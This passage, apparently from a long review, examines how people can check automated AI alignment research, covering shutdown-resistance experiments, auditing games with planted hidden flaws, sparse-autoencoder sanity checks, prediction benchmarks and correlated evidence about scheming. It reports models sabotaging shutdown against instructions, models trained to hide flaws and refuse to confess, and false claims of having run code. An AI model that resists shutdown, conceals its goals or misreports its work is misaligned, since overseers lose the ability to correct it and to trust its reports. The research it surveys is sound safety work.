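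Even good methods of checking need people to use them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, criticises forecasts in which AI systems do most alignment work during a critical period of six to twelve months. Those forecasts assume that alignment research will speed up as models become more capable, but the paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. That capacity could matter for checking. If an expert needed one working day to examine each of the August agents' 1,601 methods, checking them all would take more than six years, and a more capable agent would only add to the backlog.

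### What happened when researchers re-examined their own findings

Human alignment research offers a partial test of this dispute, because people have recently gone back to several prominent findings.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. A reader could easily conclude that the model wanted to survive.

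Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the cause. The company's interpretability team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure:

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
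| Complying took priority over everything else, including the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |

DeepMind's researchers found the explanation by reading the model's written reasoning. When Gemini did not comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. It complied every time when the shutdown came after the maths. Under the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 trials each. The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive, though they did not rule out such a drive.

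The behaviour itself was real. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. DeepMind's team had tried clearer instructions that Palisade wrote for an earlier follow-up and found them less effective than DeepMind's own.

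People also disagreed about what the DeepMind result meant. One reader argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the reasoning to worry about, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. In this reader's view, the clearer instruction overrode the reasoning without removing it. Someone defending the study replied that protecting one task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation. More trials of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the results.

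The second case concerns sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is meant to break down a language model's numerical representation of a text into a few "features", each with a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or DNA sequences. If it worked well enough, an auditor might be able to look for a feature that signals deception.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much rarer than others. All four types reproduced this version fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%.

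Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random values or kept them close to random. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

These results are good evidence that high scores on the standard measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something real. They don't prove that normal autoencoders find nothing real. In one of the handicapped versions, each feature could still move up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. A year earlier, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had reported that autoencoders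 applied to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, could get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those for trained models. This check is simple, but researchers had been publishing work with these tools since 2023.

A third case affects the August study directly. In 2025 researchers reported that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without pressure, reduces sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Africa and Arathi Mani found that this training can also reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. This is plausible, since a model that gives a false answer without pressure would learn to stick to it. The August study's winning method for deception uses a similar idea. In the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues guarded against such side effects by rejecting any method that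 made one of the ten failures significantly worse.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on scheming in AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. One of them, Herbert Terrace, first thought his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences, but when he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim's teachers had often prompted the signs.

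These cases support Carlsmith in one important respect. People found the problems with experiments that needed fairly few resources, without having to release a dangerous model. They used ordinary scientific checks: changing the instructions, trying a random version, and creating data with a known answer.

These cases also support Bowkis and colleagues. The original measurements of shutdown resistance and of the autoencoders were mostly sound, but people misinterpreted them. An agent told to improve the standard autoencoder scores might have succeeded without finding more real features, and an outside team could have replicated its scores perfectly. We know only about the errors that someone found, so we can't infer from these cases how many remain.

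### Which alignment tasks people can check

Some tasks in automated alignment research are much easier for people to check than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | How people can check the result | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about training or oversight | Run a proof checker | Whether the assumptions fit real models |
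| Raise a benchmark score | Run the method on hidden questions | Whether the score tracks the failure |
| Reduce a known failure in a small model | Have other teams write new tests and audits | Whether the gain lasts and carries over to larger models |
| Explain part of a model's internal activity | Alter that part, predict the effect and compare with a random explanation | Whether the explanation misses something important |
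| Supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor | Imitate the situation with a weak model and hidden answers | Whether the imitation resembles the real situation |
| Choose which failures to measure, and how | Ask critics, and watch for failures the measure missed | Whether the measure captures the concern |
| Decide that a model capable of serious harm is safe to release | No safe direct test exists | How much the indirect evidence is worth |

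The August study is mostly about the second and third rows, and the April study is about the fifth. The April agents' success is strong evidence that they can improve a score in an imitation of the problem. The PGR cannot settle whether the same methods would help a person supervise a model more capable than any human.

A task can become easier to check. Carlsmith notes that researchers once discussed deceptive AI systems and scalable oversight mainly in theory, and that more capable models now let them test some of those ideas. Agents could design more such experiments. People would then have to check the experiments, starting with the simple tests that revealed the problem with the autoencoder scores: whether a random method does just as well, and whether the method finds an answer the experimenters already know.

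## Making tests whose answers are known

Nobody can look up whether a new training method has made a capable model honest. But evaluators can set an agent a similar problem, one they already know the answer to, and count how often it succeeds. There are four main ways to do this:

1. Train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it.
2. Ask the agent to predict or reproduce research results that came out after its training data end.
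3. Give non-experts questions that an expert can settle, and see whether an oversight method helps them.
4. Plant errors in a body of research and count how many the reviewers catch.

The BACON and AM rediscovery tests also had known answers, but they were weak evidence because the makers had supplied so much of the answer. The newer tests are better evidence if they avoid that and the made-up problem is about as hard as the real one.

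### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and others try to find out what is wrong with it. Anthropic published the best-known game in March 2025. The model's hidden aim was to exploit mistakes in the system that scored its answers during training. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams discovered this aim.

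People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents. The first investigates a model by chatting to it, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity. In one run, it found signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and the third holds hundreds of conversations to look for worrying behaviour.

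Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 flawed models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

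*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) included controls, which the other games lacked. Of the five models in its blind audit, three had been trained to work openly against Anthropic and two had not.

| Test | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Human teams | 3 of 4 found the aim |
| 2025 auditing game | One agent | 13% of attempts |
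| 2025 auditing game | Many agents, findings pooled | 42% of attempts |
| Ten planted behaviours | Conversation agent, with a person reading its output | 7 of 10 found |
| AuditBench | Agent with chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Agent with its best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Blind audit, 2026 | Agent alone | 1 of 3 flawed models identified |
| Blind audit, 2026 | Person working with the agent | All 5 models judged correctly |

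These agents ran on older models than the best ones of late 2026, so current agents may do better than these rates. The 42% may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it. One reader of Anthropic's announcement complained that the agents missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, such as faking solutions to programming tests.

Success rates on AuditBench varied widely with how the models were trained, which the averages don't show. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A laboratory that tested its auditor only on the easiest group would expect more than twice the success rate it would get on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has gone wrong by accident.

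The agent in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and a test with only flawed models can't expose an auditor who always reports a flaw. The blind audit could, because it included two sound models. The human auditor put the chance of a flaw above 97% for each of the three flawed models and below 50% for each of the two sound ones.

In that audit, the agent's notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the bad behaviour, but the agent lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The person succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. AuditBench agents had a similar weakness. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy even though they had summaries that described it plainly.

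### Predicting results the agent has not seen

Finished research is an easier source of known answers, since someone else has already done the experiment. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives an agent only the research question from a published machine-learning paper, and the agent has to design its own study and reach the paper's main finding. A simpler test is to describe an experiment and have the agent predict the result.

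*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions of the simpler kind, drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could rely on the experts for the results they rated most predictable and run experiments for the rest, but it could not use the models' predictions this way.

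*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave newer agents up to eight hours, web access and a graphics chip to do research before ranking a set of experiments by outcome. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed only in one additive, by how much product they yielded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best of 13 agent set-ups averaged 0.478 on 100 tasks from published papers. On 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work, 12 of the 13 set-ups did significantly better than chance, so the agents had some real ability to predict.

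Tu and colleagues also found that the agents' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Someone who treated agreement among several agents as confirmation would therefore be too confident.

AI research is the closest match to what an automated alignment researcher does. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two competing ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing until they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, which raised its accuracy to 77%. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system with access to a search of older papers scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. It scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects, so it had probably learned something more general than which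 papers became popular.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can predict scores rather than pick winners. Models saw the earlier experiments in a machine-learning project and predicted the score of the next one, for 1,173 experiments. The newest models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest achievable error, which is above zero because repeated runs of an experiment give different scores. The evidence from safety research is less encouraging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that both researchers and ten leading models often failed to predict the results of six experiments.

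An evaluator could do the same with the studies in the earlier sections. For instance, an agent could have estimated the chance that the April method would work on Claude Sonnet 4 before anyone tried it. A hundred such estimates would show how well the agent judges whether a finding will carry over to a larger model, which is one of the hardest judgements for people to check.

The two main weaknesses are that the predictions are only as informative as the tests they predict, and that the supply of unseen results shrinks every time a developer trains a model on newer data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates, which have seen less of the finished research, though the results may be less informative about the strongest agents. They also suggest giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a finished project and comparing its next steps with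 what people did. This is closer to real research than predicting a result, but if the agent's next step differs from the original, somebody has to judge whether it is just as good.

### Questions that only an expert can settle

People may one day have to oversee AI systems that know more than any expert. An evaluator can imitate this with a person who knows less than the available experts. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that a specialist can judge easily and other people cannot. The procedure has four steps:

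1. Experts answer a set of questions, and the evaluator keeps their answers secret.
2. Non-experts answer the same questions alone.
3. Other non-experts answer them with the oversight method, such as advice from an AI system or a debate between two.
4. The evaluator compares both groups with the experts.

Suppose non-experts get 50% of a set of tax questions right on their own and 80% with an AI adviser that would score 85% alone. The adviser helped them, but they would have done better to accept everything it told them. The evaluator therefore needs to know the adviser's own score, and should include some advisers that argue for wrong answers, since a method that works only with a reliable adviser is a weak safeguard.

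In 2022, Anthropic reported an early proof of concept in which people did better at a task with help from a language model. A 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan had a stronger result. People answered questions about a story they could not read, while two language models that could read it argued for opposite answers. The people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

That is a large improvement, and the design accounts for bad advice, because one of the two models always defended the wrong answer. However, the models' advantage was access to a text they could quote. No hidden text settles whether an experiment on a small model applies to a much larger one. An expert in that subject has better judgement than a beginner but may still be wrong, and the test would then reward non-experts for making the same mistake.

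Bowkis and colleagues propose a version that is closer to alignment research. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems that other people solved after the agents' training cutoff. The evaluators would vary how the team is organised and how it reviews its work, and see which arrangement most often led to the right result.

### Planting errors in research

Planted errors measure how well reviewers notice a wrong answer, while the other tests measure how well agents or people find an answer. Software engineers have planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the technique for automated alignment research. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to catch them with the help of agents.

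Suppose the first team plants 40 errors, and the reviewers catch 30, or 75%. The reviewers also find 12 natural errors, which nobody planted. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, then:

natural errors in total = natural errors found ÷ catch rate = 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16

They have therefore missed four. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The table shows what happens if reviewers catch natural errors only half as often.

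| | Same catch rate | Half the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Natural errors found | 12 | 12 |
| Catch rate for natural errors | 75% | 37.5% |
| Natural errors in total | 16 | 32 |
| Natural errors missed | 4 | 20 |

The second case is the worrying one because the reviewers' records look the same as in the first. In both cases they have caught 30 planted errors, a rate of 75% that looks good, and 12 natural ones. A developer who wrongly assumes the first case will correct the 12 natural errors and expect four more to remain, when there are 20.

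A larger test would not fix this. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate for planted errors could easily be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which would put the number of missed natural errors between two and eight. Planting 4,000 errors would narrow that range a great deal, but there could still be 20 missed natural errors, because we would still not know whether natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

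Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Someone who invents an error has to recognise it as one, so planted errors tend to be kinds that people already know about. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, natural errors may also become harder to spot, and the gap between the two catch rates could widen over time.

A second group of reviewers can help tell the cases apart. Suppose specialists who have not seen the first group's findings check the same papers and find 16 natural errors, six of which the first group had also found. That suggests the first group's catch rate for natural errors is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%, as in the second case. This estimate will be too high if both groups overlook the same things, which makes two copies of one AI model a poor choice. The specialists should have different training and methods from the first group.

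*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which tests an automated tool for finding faults in benchmarks, makes a similar distinction. The creators of one benchmark confirmed 12 defects that the tool had found. This showed that those defects were real, but not how many others the tool had missed. To estimate that, the researchers used a benchmark that human experts had already independently reviewed and corrected, and counted how many of the experts' corrections the tool also found.

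Human reviewers have not done very well at finding planted errors. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and her colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers noticed no more than three of the nine. An AI reviewer could therefore miss many errors and still do better. Any comparison should also include some sound papers, so that a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything.

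### Blinding, freshness and realistic difficulty

BACON's developers knew Kepler's law, generated the data from it and picked the two columns that mattered. Blinding prevents this kind of help by keeping anyone who knows the answer away from the search. In an auditing game, the people who planted the flaw do not choose what the auditor looks at. Blinding can also keep a comparison between people and machines fair. In TasteVal, one agent designs experiments and another carries them out, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the second agent whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

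Freshness mattered less in the 1980s, because BACON had no access to physics books and could get the answer only from its makers. A language model may have been trained on the paper that the test comes from. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes a comparison of two models trained identically, except that one was also trained on documents from the benchmark. That model scored higher the more times it was trained on them.

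A cut-off date is not enough to prevent this, since results often circulate before publication and agents can search the web. Researchers have found several further checks:

- *BioStudyBench* (2026) runs each task with and without the study's data. An agent that reaches the right answer without the data has guessed or remembered it.
- *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models whether they recalled any results. They recalled none from the 39 papers in the sample, but did recall some from papers that the study had excluded because their results were already public. This suggests that the check can detect a leak.
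- *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends recording the forecasts, with a date, before anyone collects the papers that will settle them.

The last check is the most convincing and the slowest. Unpublished results, like those in the 16 private tasks of Tu and colleagues, are nearly as convincing and require no wait, as long as nobody publishes them.

Realistic difficulty is the hardest of the three to arrange. BACON.1 had three rows of perfect data and no irrelevant columns. A realistic test includes noise, false leads and the possibility that there is nothing to find. It may also withhold the score. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the agent had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5 was about 1.12 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert when it had the rule, but only 0.54 times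 as efficient when it didn't. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had been allowed to see their scores. Still, one would expect a drop, given Opus 4.8's poor results when it had to write whole papers.

Tests can also be unrealistically hard. Tu and colleagues chose most of their public tasks partly by how well GPT-6 Astra had done on them in a pilot, and their experts avoided comparisons that followed a simple trend. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how often an agent would be right about an ordinary experiment.

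### Why natural flaws may be different

A planted flaw usually comes from brief extra training on one theme. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a flaw that arises in normal training may be more diffuse. If so, auditors who are good at finding planted flaws could do badly on natural ones.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily tools can find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some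 models than in others. The quirk was often hardest to find when they had mixed it into the model's ordinary training, which is probably the closest of the seven methods to how a natural flaw arises.

Planting a flaw can also make the auditor's job artificially hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule and answering only "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reason because it no longer tended to write sentences, not because it was hiding its reasons. In a set of 19 other flawed models, one common tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. None of the 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed had fully reported whether its flawed models could still hold a normal conversation.

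A planted flaw is sometimes barely present in the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models before using them, and only seven showed the planted behaviour clearly enough to meet a standard set in advance. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right.

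So auditors' success rate on planted flaws could be higher or lower than their rate on natural ones, and repeating the game with the same models will not show which. It would help to test auditors on natural flaws that somebody has already found by a slower method. Kane and colleagues did this with an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Other researchers had run a huge automated search for prompts that made the model misbehave. They found prompts that led it to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

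Kane and colleagues reasoned that a model would pick up a behaviour more easily if it already tended towards it. They trained the model briefly on blatant examples of each behaviour, letting only a small part of its trainable parameters change. When 5% could change, the model learned to make false claims about running code 64% as strongly as it did with no restriction. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. The method agreed with the search on a flaw that nobody had planted, but they have not yet compared it with simpler methods in a realistic audit.

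An auditor using this method still has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. The tests can also use only those natural flaws that an earlier search found, which may be easier to detect than the ones it missed. Planted errors may likewise be easier to catch than natural ones.

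## From one good result to a judgement that a model is safe

Suppose an agent has a good record on problems with known answers, and its latest alignment method has passed every check so far. A developer still needs to know whether the method works on other tasks and other models. If it does, the developer must judge how much the method adds to the evidence that a particular model is safe to release.

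### The April methods on new tasks and a production model

The April agents developed their methods on chat data, so mathematics and coding were a fair test of whether the methods worked elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tested two of the leading methods, allowing themselves to adjust the settings but not to add or remove parts. The best method recovered 0.94 of the performance gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, compared with 0.97 on chat. According to Anthropic, the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 of the gap in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

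The second method relies heavily on the guesses the strong model makes before any training, and those guesses are much weaker in coding than in mathematics. This explanation is useful because a developer can measure how good those guesses are on a new task before using the method.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used a different method from the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ones, with a score of 0.78 on chat. It works as follows:

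1. Before training, ask the strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Record how strongly it prefers one reply each time.
3. Use these preferences to estimate where the weak teacher has probably made a mistake, and adjust the labels.
4. Train the student on the adjusted labels, use its answers to adjust them again, and repeat.

The half-point gain on Sonnet 4 was within the noise. The model's preferences before training were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew because they made it answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test, but they came up with it after the failure and it has not been tested.

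Both failures seem to have the same cause. The methods use the strong model's own judgement to correct the teacher, so they can correct little when that judgement is poor or hard to extract. A search on small models may also discard methods that could work on larger ones. Approaches based on trial-and-error training mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

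### The August methods on new tests and larger models

In the August study, the top-ranked method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these held-out benchmarks were more familiar than others. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues used unseen games from a collection that the agents were already working on. For privacy, they used questions from a familiar benchmark about a different law. The prompt-injection test was less familiar because the model had to use software tools, so success on it is better evidence that a method works elsewhere than success on a few more games.

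Chen and colleagues also applied a leading method for each failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and all ten methods kept their advantage on the held-out benchmark. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, such as Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama. This is encouraging because a method that depended on a quirk of Llama would probably have failed. But the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters, and nobody has reported trying the methods on a production model.

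The later runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and the trial on Claude Opus 4.8 do not fill this gap, because in those experiments the agents searched for new methods on the larger model itself. A developer might accept this, since she could run the search on her own model, but it takes far more computing power. Each of the two week-long runs used 96 high-end chips, whereas a method in the main study needed one chip for half an hour.

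The Petri audits were another test of transfer, and the gains on the small models mostly held on the larger ones too. But a small benchmark gain does not guarantee a safer model in the audits. One of the lowest-ranked methods for deception slightly improved the benchmark score but made the model worse in the audit, where it scored 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model (lower is safer).

Averages can also hide the result that matters most. The winning method on the 32-billion-parameter model improved all ten kinds of behaviour. It closed 54% of the gap to a perfect score for sexual content, but only 12% for misinformation and 9% for helping people cause harm, the category most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

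### What the capability check could miss

The capability check in the August study had 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that tested whether a model followed instructions. For each score, Chen and colleagues calculated a 95% interval, a range that allows for luck in the choice of questions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's interval was entirely below the untrained model's.

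Suppose an untrained model follows 70% of the 200 instructions, which gives an interval of about 64% to 76%. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so it falls entirely below 64% only if the model scores about 57% or less. A method that lowered the score by 12 points, to 58%, would therefore pass.

This is why the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. For example, the winning method for reward hacking passed even though the model's mathematics score fell by 10 points.

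Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models. If the training had no effect on this ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The loss was therefore almost certainly real, even though every method passed. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", though it acknowledges that other abilities, which nobody measured, may have suffered.

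A stricter check would reverse the burden of proof. The developer would choose the largest acceptable loss, say three points, and approve a method only with good evidence that its loss was smaller. A small test would then make approval less likely instead of more likely. Halving the smallest drop that a test can detect takes four times as many questions, so going from 12 points to three takes about 16 times as many, or 3,200 instead of 200. Testing every attempt this way would be a lot of work, but only the method that a developer plans to use needs the larger test.

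For other safeguards, too, readers need to know how large a problem must be before the check catches it. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, 135 of the 340 scored submissions did worse than the untrained model on the test of whether a model helps people cause harm. The check for such losses counted only statistically significant ones, and it rejected just two submissions across all ten behaviours. Many of the 135 losses may have been due to chance, but more than two may have been real.

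The limit on refusals dealt with a more obvious problem. When agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark called HarmBench, the methods that broke the limit closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed only 29%. One of the rejected methods left a model that answered just 6% of harmless requests, so far below the 58% minimum that even a fairly rough check would catch it.

### What an outside replication should change

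An outside team should first repeat the experiment exactly. Chen and colleagues found that the results for sycophancy varied more between repeats of the same set-up than between some of the set-ups they were comparing, so a single run can mislead. After that, the team should change the parts that the original result might depend on:

| What to change | What it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
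| Data | The method uses a peculiarity of one dataset | The second April method made coding worse |
| Model | The method needs an ability that other models lack or do not show | One April method had no clear effect on Sonnet 4 |
| Evaluator | One way of scoring exaggerates the gain | The deception method closed 82% of the gap on benchmarks, but little over a quarter in audits |
| Team | The result depends on choices that the first team made without noticing | Apparently no outside replication yet |

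At first, it is best to change only one part of the setup at a time. The Sonnet 4 trial changed the model, the data and the training system together, so nobody can be sure which caused the failure. An outside team could try the same method on a larger open model with the original chat data, and then on the original models with new data. Once the team knows what the method depends on, it can change everything at once, which is closer to what a developer will do.

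Different analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data, even when the analysts are AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running Anthropic's Claude Code independently tested six hypotheses about financial markets on the same trading data. They disagreed about as much as human research teams had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

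These disagreements can arise even when the work is good. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which reviews earlier research of this kind, describes a study in which 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review. Even among sound analyses, the choice of model and the persona that researchers gave it affected the conclusions. A laboratory could therefore run several respectable analyses and publish only one that gave the answer it hoped for. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends repeating any AI data analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

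### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even a well-replicated result covers only one behaviour or one method. Deciding whether to release a model requires combining many such results into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define this as an estimate of the probability that a new model is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment can be a detailed written argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. It should be calibrated, so that if assessors put the risk of scheming at 1% for many models, about 1% of those models turn out to be scheming.

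Reviewers can miss errors in individual papers, but an assessment can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then report favourable results, each three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is.

If the ten papers are independent, together they multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Odds that started at 4 to 1 become 236,196 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 4 in a million.

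Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, for example that a model's behaviour comes from a stable character it acquired in training. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case the papers would look just as favourable for a scheming model. Imagine 10,000 models in this position, and assume for simplicity that a model that is not scheming always gets ten favourable papers:

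- 8,000 models are not scheming, and all of them get ten favourable papers.
- 1,800 are scheming and the assumption is true. Each paper has a one-in-three chance of being favourable, so on average only 0.03 of these models get ten.
- 200 are scheming and the assumption is false. All 200 get ten favourable papers.

Of the 8,200 models with ten favourable papers, 200 (2.4%) are scheming. This is almost 6,000 times the risk the developer would calculate if she treated the papers as independent. The next table shows what further work would achieve.

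| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.0004% |
| Five papers that share the assumption | 2.5% |
| Ten papers that share it | 2.4% |
| A hundred papers that share it | 2.4% |
| Ten that share it, plus one equally strong paper that does not | 0.8% |
| Ten that share it, after other work cuts the chance that it is false to 1% | 0.25% |

In this case, the sixth to the hundredth papers reduce the risk by almost nothing. One paper that does not rely on the assumption cuts the risk by about two-thirds, and testing the assumption itself could cut it by nine-tenths. As a rough rule, papers that share an assumption cannot reduce the risk much below the starting risk multiplied by the chance that the assumption is false, which here is 20% × 10%, or 2%.

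The numbers are invented, and real papers usually share only some of their assumptions. Shared errors can also make a safe model look dangerous. But a developer is more likely to release a model when the errors make it look safe, so those are the errors that will do harm.

The risk also builds up if each generation of agents helps to assess the next, as in the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe. If every assessment left an independent 2.4% risk of releasing a scheming model, the chance of releasing at least one in ten generations would be about 22%.

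### How much AI models' errors overlap

Bowkis and colleagues give three reasons why errors in different papers may be correlated. The agents may share parameters, training data and the biases of whatever scored them in training. The human reviewers may have the same blind spots, and the papers may use the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it could not would become unreliable at once.

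None of this is unique to machines, since nineteenth-century physicists shared a belief in the aether. But Bowkis and colleagues expect more overlap among AI agents, and some evidence from other tasks supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is large.

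A simple formula turns such a correlation into a number of independent opinions:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges that picked the better of two answers. The errors of ten small open judges had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8.

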